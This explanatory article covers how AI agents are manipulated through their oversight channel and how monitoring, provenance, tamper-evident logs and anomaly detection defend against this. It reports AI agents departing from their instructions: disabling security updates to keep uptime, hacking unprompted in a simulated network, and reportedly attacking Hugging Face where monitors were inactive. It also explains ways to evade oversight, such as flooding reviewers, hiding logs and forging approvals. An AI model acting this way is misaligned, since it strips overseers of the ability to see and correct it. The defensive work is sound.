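# Manipulation of AI Agents Through Their Oversight Channel: Monitoring, Anomaly Detection and Policy Enforcement

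## The oversight channel and how an agent's behaviour can be altered through it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It reads something, decides what to do, does it and uses the result to decide what to do next, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Each action an agent takes through software, such as a database query, a payment or an edit to a file, is called a tool call. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts distinguish agents from ordinary language models by their autonomy, long-term planning and ability to work towards loosely specified objectives. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

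The term "oversight channel" has no settled definition. Here it means all the paths by which people and supervising software instruct an agent, limit what it may do, approve some of its actions, watch it and correct its mistakes. These paths include the logs and alerts that the software around the agent produces so that people know what it is doing.

Anyone who can write to those paths, or corrupt what the overseers see, can alter the agent's behaviour without changing the model. An agent is manipulated when someone alters its behaviour without the authority to do so.

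### What goes down and what comes up

In a simple, invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle a thousand refund requests a day. For each request, the agent starts a fresh session, reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either pays the refund itself or passes the request to a clerk. Under its written guidance, it pays only when the item is cheap and the fault is obvious. Over many weeks, it has approved 5% of requests without human review, about 50 a day.

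The oversight channel affects this agent in four ways. The operator places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. A policy engine, which is software outside the model, checks each proposed payment against written rules and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Clerks approve or refuse the requests they receive. Developers later adjust the agent using feedback the retailer collects, such as customer ratings and clerks' corrections.

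The oversight channel gives the retailer a trace of each session, which is the ordered record of messages, reasoning where available, tool calls and results. The retailer also receives the agent's own explanations ("item arrived broken, photo attached") and any alerts the monitoring software raises.

The two directions of the channel depend on each other. A clerk who approves a payment relies on a summary sent up the channel, and her approval then goes back down it. If the summary is false, an honest clerk can still authorise the wrong payment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory human approval for some decisions, and audit and reversal after the task. Each of these control points needs accurate information coming up the channel and a working way to send commands back down.

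Language models receive instructions, customer messages, retrieved documents and past conversation all as text, which creates a difficulty that older software mostly lacks. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), describes how a model may treat retrieved content as part of its prompt when the surrounding software does not clearly separate the two. A sentence can therefore gain authority over the model just because of where it appears.

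### The same ground in published threat taxonomies

Security researchers have described much of this under other names. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) sorts nine threats into five domains, one of which, governance circumvention, contains two threats. In oversight saturation, an attacker floods the overseers with trivial events. In governance evasion and obfuscation, an attacker obscures the record of who did what or keeps each step below the threshold at which monitoring software reacts.

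Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and arrived at similar categories. They call the flooding "oversight degradation" and weak or bypassed human sign-off "oversight and approval manipulation". They also treat "oversight and accountability" as a security property alongside confidentiality and availability. An agent has this property when its consequential actions stay observable and attributable, and when supervisors keep the information and authority they need to stop it.

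Neither taxonomy treats the oversight channel as a single category. Both place most of its upward half under governance and split the downward half across other categories, so a rewritten goal counts as a threat to goals and a falsified record as a threat to memory. This is sensible for cataloguing techniques, but it hides from defenders that these alterations all arrive by paths whose contents the agent normally obeys.

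The evidence behind the vocabulary is also limited. Narajala and Narayan describe their framework as primarily theoretical. A panel of seven researchers and practitioners reviewed it, but nobody tested the nine threats systematically against live systems. Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 studies that ran real attacks and released code or data. Most of these studies concern prompt injection (instructions planted in text the agent reads), jailbreaks (inputs that get round safety restrictions), falsified memory and hostile tools. Oversight between people and agents receives much less attention, though Baek and colleagues caution that this describes their selection and not the whole field.

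### Changed standing instructions: the Grok case

The simplest way to alter an agent's behaviour is to edit its system prompt. This requires write access to a configuration file or to the process that deploys it, and the person with that access is usually an employee, a contractor or someone using their credentials. Dehghantanha therefore treats the insider or developer as a separate class of adversary, and places the system prompt inside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the whole system's security.

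Editing the agent's instructions does not change the model. Every session that starts after the edit runs on the new text, and the agent follows it as faithfully as it followed the old one. Its reasoning may be sound at every step, which is why Baek and colleagues warn that consistent reasoning does not make the objective legitimate. The edit leaves a difference between the deployed text and the last approved version, if somebody kept one, and a change in behaviour whose start can be dated.

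A public example involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that answers users on the social network X. A system prompt governs a chatbot like Grok in the same way that it governs an agent handling payments.

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed a new line in its system prompt, which xAI had made public. The line told Grok to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change thinking it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it. The company reverted the change once people pointed it out. Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that the system was "working as it should" because the prompts were open. According to eWeek,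 he also said that code reviewers had missed the change before release.

Three months later it happened again, far more visibly. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody modified the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name and a request to confirm a baseball player's salary. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and two other outlets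 then confirmed it independently.

The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published an explanation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) reported that xAI attributed the change to an employee. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, in a statement that appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

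xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to incidents.

These measures address different failures. A check that rejects unreviewed edits would have stopped the change in May but not the one in February, which reviewers had the chance to catch. Publishing the prompt helps with both, as long as the published version is the one the company runs. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison found that xAI had not met this condition. The company had blamed a later run of antisemitic replies partly on a sentence in the prompt, but that sentence appeared nowhere in the published history. Willison's explanation was that staff updated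 the public copy by hand. The repository was still public on xAI's GitHub page in September 2026.

Publishing the prompt also reveals only one of the ways an agent's behaviour can be altered. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025 Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected further training of the model or some adjustment to its outputs. It inferred this from Grok's behaviour, and other causes are possible, but a reader of the prompt cannot see changes made elsewhere in the channel. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about the other mechanisms.

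Outsiders spotted both incidents first, but both were easy to spot. In February they could read the altered text, and in May the effect was so crude that a question about baseball exposed it. Users would have had very little to notice if an edit had shifted only one answer in a hundred and nobody outside could see the prompt.

### False authority in stored history

A language model keeps no memory between calls. The software around it, often called the harness, stores the conversation and sends it back at every step. If the stored history contains a line in which a manager grants permission, the agent will usually proceed as though a manager had granted it.

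Researchers at the security company Darktrace exploited this dependence in 2026. IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?* reports that they manipulated an agent's harness so that the agent believed it was taking part in an authorised security exercise while an attacker was steering it. Phil Harris, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told the outlet that the work was nothing "expressly remarkable" and that the attacker first has to get into the repository where the data sits. That requirement limits the finding, but it also shows defenders what to protect. Harris suggested asking suppliers whether their harness trusts stored conversation history, why it does so, and whether it verifies a cryptographic signature on the model's past responses, which would reveal any later edit.

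Long-term memory can be easier to reach than conversation history, because many agents write to it themselves from material they have read. False entries also outlast the session. Narajala and Narayan describe a loop in which an agent acts on a planted belief, logs the result, and later retrieves its own log as evidence that the belief was right. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tested a modest form of memory tampering by altering the historical log file kept by a prototype agent that monitored network traffic. Across that test and a second one, which flooded the prototype with replayed traffic, its updates slowed and its computing load rose. These results come from one small system and measure performance, not obedience to a false order, so they only partly support the general concern about memory tampering.

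This kind of alteration leaves behind a false entry that looks like every other entry. A reviewer who reads the trace afterwards sees a manager's approval followed by an action that fits it. Only an independent record, such as the approval system's own log, would show that no manager approved anything.

### Corrupted feedback

Developers adjust agents in response to ratings, corrections and measures of success. If those signals come from the public, an attacker with enough accounts or time may be able to manipulate them without privileged access. Otherwise, the attacker needs write access to the stored ratings or the training process.

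Feedback can alter an agent more deeply than a line of text can, by changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the preferences it keeps in memory. Narajala and Narayan give the example of a security agent that receives manipulated feedback rewarding speed over verification. Over many sessions, it comes to classify suspicious access as an acceptable "efficiency optimization". Zambare and colleagues list a similar danger for their network monitor, which might come to favour performance over security.

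Corrupted feedback changes an agent's behaviour gradually, while the system prompt stays the same. A defender sees this gradual change, called drift, but drift also has many innocent causes. It can even be harmful without an attacker. In 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot overly sycophantic, as SpaceDaily briefly mentions. Defenders can find evidence of corrupted feedback mainly by checking where the ratings came from and whether they cluster in odd ways.

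### Altered policies

Suppose the retailer's policy engine sends every refund above $50 to a clerk, and someone with administrator rights raises the limit to $80. The agent's instructions and reasoning stay the same, and it proposes the same refunds as before, but more of them go through without a clerk's review.

An agent's own trace is nearly useless for detecting a change to the policy rules, since the agent did nothing new. The evidence is in the rules' change history, if the operator keeps versions, and in the policy engine's statistics, which show fewer blocks and escalations.

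A sound policy can also fail, without any change to its text, when the system stops consulting it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a customer-support agent that checks its permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the stored answer afterwards. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component attached to the agent can reach account functions that should require a new check for every request.

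### Overseers who see too much or too little

The remaining alterations target the people and software overseeing the agent rather than the agent's orders. An attacker can overload overseers with only the ability to trigger events that demand attention. For the refund agent, this could mean sending in many odd requests, so that the clerks' queue fills and they miss real problems. Such alert overload is at least conspicuous, and Narajala and Narayan rate its detection difficulty as medium.

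To hide activity from overseers, an attacker generally needs access to the logs or to an agent that already has it. Agencies from five countries give the hypothetical example of a maintenance agent with broad permission to write to files. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

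A complete record can also mislead overseers. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's wide privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. Because the attacker acts under the trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and overseers detect the attack late.

When records are obscured, the agent may at first behave no differently, but errors and abuses that somebody would have stopped continue. The signs are a surge in volume, a gap in a sequence, or a disagreement between two records of the same event. Narajala and Narayan rate obscured records as "extreme", their category for changes that are hardest to detect, which they define as indistinguishable from normal operation without specialised analysis. They give false memory the same grade and corrupted goals the grade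 below. It is plausible that alterations that imitate ordinary records are the hardest to detect, but the grades are informed opinion and nobody has measured them.

### Manipulation, error and unprompted departure

An agent can go wrong without anyone interfering. It may make a mistake, such as misreading a date or inventing an order number. It may also depart from its instructions unprompted, pursuing its task in ways its operators never wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Darktrace reported another case alongside its work on the harness. According to IT Brew, agents in a simulated company network used traditional hacking techniques to reach an objective, although nobody had instructed them to and no attacker was present.

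Manipulation differs from these cases in its cause, but a monitor mostly detects effects. If the refund agent's unreviewed approvals go up, somebody may have loosened its guidance, the retailer may have introduced a new returns form that the agent misreads, or the agent may have settled into approving doubtful claims because that closes them faster. There may also be nothing wrong, for example if a batch of kettles arrived broken. In each case the trace contains the same sequence of request, lookup, short justification and payment, and the number of approvals rises by the same amount.

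An agent's output may not show whether an unauthorised edit or an approved instruction caused it, as a case involving Grok illustrates. On 15 May 2025, the day after the unauthorised edit, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed that answer to the edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. But the prompts that xAI published on GitHub that week included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, as Newsday reported. Those approved instructions could plausibly have produced the same reply, and nobody outside the company can determine which was responsible.

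Even the description of the edit as "unauthorised" rests on xAI's account. The Decoder openly doubted it, pointing out that the altered answers matched views Musk had promoted himself. Whether an edit was manipulation depends on who made it and with what permission, which the output alone can't show. An investigator has to compare the instructions deployed through the channel with the approved ones and find out who changed them. A monitor can show only that behaviour has departed from what the operator expects, but it can do so early enough for someone to investigate.

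### Two measures of a monitor

Two measures of how well a monitor does that job are its detection rate, the share of manipulated sessions that raise an alert, and its false-alarm rate, the share of normal sessions that raise one. Suppose a retailer tests its monitor on 200 sessions deliberately run under altered guidance and 1,000 normal ones. If 150 of the altered sessions and 30 of the normal ones trigger alerts, the detection rate is 75% (150/200) and the false-alarm rate is 3% (30/1,000).

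A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate each mean little alone. A monitor that raises an alert on every session detects all manipulation but is useless. Most monitors compute a suspicion score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to increase both rates, so the operator has to choose a balance between them. An operator would probably also want an alert when the agent makes a serious mistake without being manipulated, so whoever reports a false-alarm rate has to decide whether such sessions count as normal.

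Suppose someone changes one phrase in the refund agent's guidance, so that the agent may pay when a fault is "likely" rather than only when it is "obvious". Unreviewed approvals rise from 5% to 6% of requests, or from about 50 to about 60 a day. All thousand of the day's sessions now count as manipulated, because the agent runs them all under the altered text. But about 990 of them end exactly as they would have before, and the other ten end in small refunds with reasonable-sounding justifications.

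## What continuous monitoring records

Continuous monitoring means recording what an agent does while it works and checking the record soon enough to step in. A monitor can notice an edit as small as the one from "obvious" to "likely" only if the trace includes events that show it.

### One refund, event by event

Suppose a customer wants $62 back for a coffee grinder that will not start. The refund exceeds the retailer's $50 limit, so a clerk has to approve it.

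When the session opens, the harness should record a hash of the system prompt it loaded. A hash is a short string that software computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text, even a single letter, produces a different string. This makes it a better record than a version number that staff type in by hand, since someone who edits the prompt without permission can leave the number unchanged. One hash per session would show which session was the first to run with the edited prompt.

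The agent then calls the model. The trace should record the model's name, its full input and its output. The input includes the stored history, so a planted permission will appear in the input and possibly nowhere else.

The trace next records the tool calls, one to look up the order and another to request the refund. Their arguments matter more than the tools' names, because honest and manipulated sessions call the same refund tool and differ only in the amount, the order or the card. The trace should also include the results, which help show where an error arose. If the agent requests $92 after the order system returns a price of $62, something went wrong inside the agent, but if the order system returned $92, the fault lies elsewhere.

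The approval system, not the agent, should create the approval record. The record should include the clerk's identity, the time, her decision and the exact summary she saw. If that summary mentioned a photo the customer never sent, the saved text shows where the false claim was introduced.

The last event is the final effect, here the entry in the payment provider's ledger. A tool result that reads "refund succeeded" is only a message about the payment. These records come from several systems, so they need a shared session identifier to link them.

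### Telemetry standards in 2026

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with named fields. An agent session becomes a tree of spans, with one for the agent's run and one beneath it for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows this for the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code.

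OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation and the model. An operator has to turn on the fields for the system prompt and messages. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also requires an operator to turn on the fields for a tool call's arguments and result. It advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they take up a lot of storage, may fall under privacy rules and often need stricter access controls than ordinary operational data.

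With those defaults, the trace of the coffee-grinder session would show that the agent called the refund tool and how long the call took, but not the $62 or the text of the prompt. It would include the agent's version number only if the retailer's software supplied one. The fields for agent runs and tool calls don't include one for human approval, so the retailer would have to add its own.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that two months later the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release there. A monitoring rule that looks for a field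 under its old name will find nothing after an update and may raise no alert, so operators have to pin the version they use and test their rules when it changes.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Barclays, describes an event schema that is meant to capture more of what happens between tool calls. It adds "cognitive" events to the usual record, such as setting a goal, starting a plan or reading from memory. It also covers actions, such as tool calls and requests for permission, and coordination, such as launching a second agent or escalating to a person. Every event includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy context.

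On 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, against 93.98% for OpenTelemetry combined with a policy engine and 68.52% for the commercial tool LangSmith with the same engine. The test setup favoured MI9, though. A language model wrote the traces in MI9's own event format, another did the scoring, and neither alternative used the cognitive events. In a real deployment, those events have to come from the framework the agent is built on, and some frameworks expose little beyond actions. Even for LangChain, which the paper counts among the better-instrumented frameworks, the appendix lists only "limited cognitive events".

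### Three places to make the record

The same session looks different depending on where the recording software sits.

| Place of recording | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Prompt, stored history, tool requests, reasoning where available | What a program does after the agent starts it; anything a compromised harness leaves out or falsifies |
| The gateway to models and tools | Every call that passes through, with its arguments and reply | Planning and tools inside the agent; calls that take another route |
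| The operating system or network | Processes, opened files, connections | The purpose of an action; the content of encrypted traffic, unless software captures it before encryption |

Records from the agent's own software are the most detailed and the easiest to corrupt. They also cover only what happens inside that software. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that follows a malicious instruction and plants a backdoor. The agent's log records a successful call to run a script and the system log records a process writing to a file, but neither log is enough to tell what happened.

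The security company Sysdig says that about seven processes run in the operating system for every action an agent writes in its log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. This is a vendor's claim from a product announcement that describes neither the agents nor the method behind the figure. A single ordinary command can start many processes, so the figure does not mean that agents hide six actions for each one they log. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, argues that a disagreement between an agent's report and its observed actions is itself a detection.

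Finding such disagreements requires matching the two records. AgentSight does this with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentSight captures the agent's exchanges with the model in decrypted form and records new processes, opened files and network connections. To link a model's reply to a system event, it checks whether the process that caused the event descends from the agent, whether the event follows the reply within a fraction of a second, and whether a file name or command from the reply reappears in the event.

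Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a coding agent that read hidden instructions on a web page and sent a password file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model that read them identified the attack with high confidence. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average, ranging from 0.4% when compiling code to 4.9% when writing it. The results are encouraging, but they come from one planted attack and three tasks, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate.

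Kernel records would add little for the refund agent, whose actions are requests to remote services. A connection to the payment provider looks much the same in those records whether the refund is $6 or $600. The gateway and the provider's ledger are far more informative for this agent. For an agent with command-line access, however, the kernel may hold the only full record of what ran.

### Which input led to which action

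Even a complete list of events may not show why the agent requested a particular amount. Provenance is the record of how inputs, steps and actions connect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a graph and distinguishes between an input influencing an action and justifying it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. In the refund session, the order record justifies paying $62. A planted line in the history might cause the agent to request $92, but it would not justify the extra $30.

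One way to collect provenance is to ask the agent for it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds required fields to each tool for the agent to state the source of every argument, then builds a graph from the answers. A manipulated agent also fills in these fields, so its answers may be false. Software outside the agent can check some of the answers by comparing each value with its stated source. If the agent reports that $92 came from the order record and the record shows $62, the stated source is wrong. This check does not work for a judgement such as "the fault is obvious", because there is no value to look up.

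The survey of 71 works found little reporting of traces that would reveal later tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested the whole chain of provenance. The survey collected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed others.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash chain makes edits to a log visible by calculating each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and dollar amount, and keeps the last two digits as the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

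Suppose the agent requests $62 and the clerk approves $62, but the provider pays out $92. The three hashes are:

- Entry 1, request for $62: 0 × 7 + 1 + 62 = 63
- Entry 2, approval of $62: 63 × 7 + 2 + 62 = 505, which gives 05
- Entry 3, payment of $92: 5 × 7 + 3 + 92 = 130, which gives 30

An insider now changes the approval to $92 so that it matches the payment. Anyone who recalculates entry 2 gets 63 × 7 + 2 + 92 = 535, or 35, but the stored hash is 05. If the insider replaces 05 with 35, entry 3 no longer matches its stored hash of 30, because 35 × 7 + 3 + 92 = 340, or 40. An insider who can rewrite the whole log can change that hash to 40 too, and then every entry matches. Anyone checking the log can then detect the edit only by comparing the final hash with a copy of the original, 30, stored somewhere the insider cannot reach.

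Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, chains its log in this way and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage. It acknowledges that operators can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the log with such a copy. The comparison also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The copy doesn't protect entries written after it was made. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that when a company runs its own log, an outside auditor still has to trust the company. It proposes recording hashes on a public blockchain and keeping the sensitive records private.

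Even then, the chain proves only that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since. If the harness wrote "clerk approved $92" when no clerk had approved anything, the chain would preserve the false entry. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

### Coverage and sampling

Suppose the retailer records 80% of sessions, and its detector raises an alert on 95% of the manipulated sessions it examines. If the gaps in recording are random, the detector catches at most 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all manipulated sessions, and even a perfect detector would catch only 80%.

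The detection rate depends on the share of manipulated sessions that the retailer records, which may be well below 80%. If the retailer records only half of them, the rate falls to 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5%, even though overall coverage has not changed. Recording gaps tend to be concentrated in particular places, such as an old version of the software or a test environment, and problems can start there. In July 2026, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing company Hugging Face began where monitors were inactive.

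An operator can also choose to leave the gaps in its monitoring where the risk is lower. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends monitoring high-stakes agents heavily and others lightly. It cites network security, where engineers log perhaps one packet in 1,000 and concentrate their monitoring where the risk lies.

How much a sample misses depends on the kind of manipulation. A 1% sample of the refund agent's work covers about ten sessions a day. That is enough to detect an edited prompt, because every session runs on the new text and a single unfamiliar prompt hash reveals the change. But the sample would miss a forged approval in one session 99% of the time. Prompt hashes are small enough that the retailer could record one for every session and sample only the bulkier content.

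### What it costs to keep everything

The records are large partly because the harness resends the conversation at every step. If each of 40 steps adds 2 kilobytes, the new material comes to 80 kilobytes, but recording the full input each time takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,640 kilobytes, about 20 times as much. The retailer could store each piece once and keep a hash of the full input at every step, which would still show whether someone had altered the history between steps. For busy or sensitive systems, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends storing the content separately and keeping only a reference to it in the trace.

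Srikumar and Nguyen consider full recording impractical for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, because of the cost of storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They add that more money would not fully solve the problem, because the data sits with several companies that do not share it. The retailer would have a similar problem if its model, gateway and payment service came from different suppliers. Real-time analysis adds to the cost. Anthropic's classifiers for screening model outputs once added 23% to computing costs, and the company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on suspicious traffic.

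Privacy conflicts with the needs of an investigation. A full refund trace contains the customer's name, purchases, complaints and perhaps a photo of her kitchen, most of which the people monitoring for manipulation don't need to see every day. Srikumar and Nguyen want the shared trace format to specify from the start what operators log, who may read it and how long they keep it, though some laws also require operators to keep certain logs.

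Deleting old entries would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating its hashes from a digest of the content, so the operator can erase the content and still verify the chain. After the erasure, an investigator can prove that a clerk approved the refund but can no longer read the summary that persuaded her. A retailer that expects slow manipulation, such as corrupted feedback, therefore has reason to keep the content longer than everyday debugging requires.

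## Anomaly detection: learning normal behaviour and measuring departures

A retailer that records every refund session soon has more traces than its staff can read. Anomaly detection helps staff choose which ones to examine. Software uses past traces to build a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour, called the baseline. It then gives each new trace an anomaly score, which measures how far the trace departs from the baseline, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

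### Origins in intrusion detection

Security researchers developed anomaly detection decades before language-model agents existed. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) starts from the hypothesis that a break-in involves abnormal use of a computer. Someone with a stolen password, for example, might log in at an unusual hour or from an unusual place. Her model keeps a profile of each user's normal activity and compares new audit records with it.

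Nine years later, Stephanie Forrest, Steven Hofmeyr and colleagues applied the idea to programs instead of people. For *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), they recorded system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. They moved a short window along the calls from normal runs and stored the orderings they found. When they attacked the mail program sendmail, its calls included orderings they had not stored.

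An agent's tool calls also form a sequence, so the same approach can be applied to them. But Forrest and her colleagues ignored the arguments of the calls. A monitor that did the same for a refund agent could not distinguish a legitimate $12 refund from a fraudulent $49 one, because the agent would make the same call at the same point in the sequence for both.

The main alternative, signature matching, compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious file. A specific signature produces few false alarms and identifies the attack, but it can't detect an attack that nobody has described. It is hard to imagine a signature for changing "obvious" to "likely" in the refund agent's guidance. An anomaly detector needs no description of the attack, but it also flags harmless changes, such as a new returns form, and misses attacks that stay within the normal range.

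### From traces to a threshold

According to the review *LLM4Log* (2026), most detectors for software logs split the log into sessions, turn each session into a representation that a program can compare, and compute a score. To use this method on an agent, the operator must first collect normal traces and fit a baseline to them.

The traces have to record normal behaviour. If someone edited the refund agent's prompt before collection began, the edited behaviour becomes the baseline. The traces also have to cover the agent's ordinary variation, because a language model can do the same task in different ways. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running the agent repeatedly through the same scenarios to measure how much its behaviour varies. Commercial products tend to use live data instead. The software company Boomi, for example, calculates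 each agent's normal range from the agent's last 30 days of activity, according to the company's *Detecting anomalies*. A moving window saves the operator from refitting the baseline by hand, but a slow manipulation can become part of the baseline.

The next choice is which features of a session to measure. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for groups of cooperating agents, uses how long model calls take and how many tokens (pieces of words) go in and out. Other detectors count tools, measure the length of tool results, or calculate the share of calls that write data rather than read it. These features are all metadata, which describe the session without using its text.

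Metadata alone may not be enough to detect attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the inputs to tools, their outputs or both. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only metadata reached about 0.64. Those that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and results, reached between 0.89 and 0.975.

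The gap makes sense, since these attacks changed the content of calls but mostly kept their order. But the figures may overstate how well the content features work. Eight models produced the normal sessions, while all the attacks targeted a single model, so a classifier could have improved its score by recognising that model's style.

Zavrak also found that including sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data inflated the metadata classifier's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.898. The classifier had partly learned which tools belonged to which task.

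Finally, the operator sets a threshold. The retailer could score 1,000 normal sessions that it did not use to fit the baseline, and place the threshold so that ten of them exceed it. That gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, or ten alerts a day. Because this estimate rests on only ten sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

The result also depends on how the operator estimates normal variation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a drift monitor on simulated agents using two different estimates. The same three healthy agents scored between 70% and 83% of the threshold with one estimate and exceeded it by more than 20% with the other.

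### Scoring a single session

A Markov chain is a simple model of a sequence in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before. To fit one to the refund agent, the retailer counts how often each tool call follows each other call in normal sessions. The log-likelihood of a new sequence of calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is then

log P = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | aₙ₋₁)

where P(a₂ | a₁) is the probability that call a₂ comes next after a₁. Unlikely sequences have very negative log-likelihoods, so the anomaly score is the same number with its sign reversed.

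Suppose 99% of normal sessions begin by looking up the order, 0.9% go straight to a clerk and 0.1% start with a payment. After the lookup, the agent passes 55% of requests to a clerk, checks a photo for 44% and pays immediately in 1% of cases. After checking a photo, it pays in 9% of cases and passes the rest to a clerk. These invented figures give the familiar 5% of requests that the agent approves without review. Four possible sessions score as follows, with scores calculated using natural logarithms.

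| Session | Calculation | Score | Score per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, pass to clerk | −ln 0.99 − ln 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Look up, check photo, pay | −ln 0.99 − ln 0.44 − ln 0.09 | 3.24 | 1.08 |
| Look up, pay | −ln 0.99 − ln 0.01 | 4.62 | 2.31 |
| Pay | −ln 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

The last column divides by the number of calls, since long sessions would otherwise score high just because of their length. A threshold of 2 per call would flag every session in which the agent pays without checking a photo. It would also flag the harmless sessions that go straight to a clerk, because their single call is rare and scores −ln 0.009 = 4.71. Together these make up about 2% of normal sessions, so the retailer would get about 20 false alarms a day.

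A step that never occurred in the training data has an estimated probability of zero, which makes the score infinite. Developers usually avoid this by adding a small count to every possible step. A more serious limitation is that the chain uses only one previous call, so it can't represent a rule such as "pay only if a manager approved earlier in the session" when other calls come between the approval and the payment.

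Mahalanobis distance suits features that are quantities rather than sequences. For a session with feature values x, it is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ holds the averages from normal sessions and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is large when a session has an unusual combination of values, even if each value alone is unremarkable.

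Suppose normal refund sessions take in 2,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and last 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. Longer inputs usually take longer to process, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. One session takes in 3,000 tokens and lasts 14 seconds. Another takes in only 1,000 tokens and also lasts 14 seconds. Every one of these values is two standard deviations from its average. If z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the averages in standard deviations and r is the correlation, the formula for two features becomes

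D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

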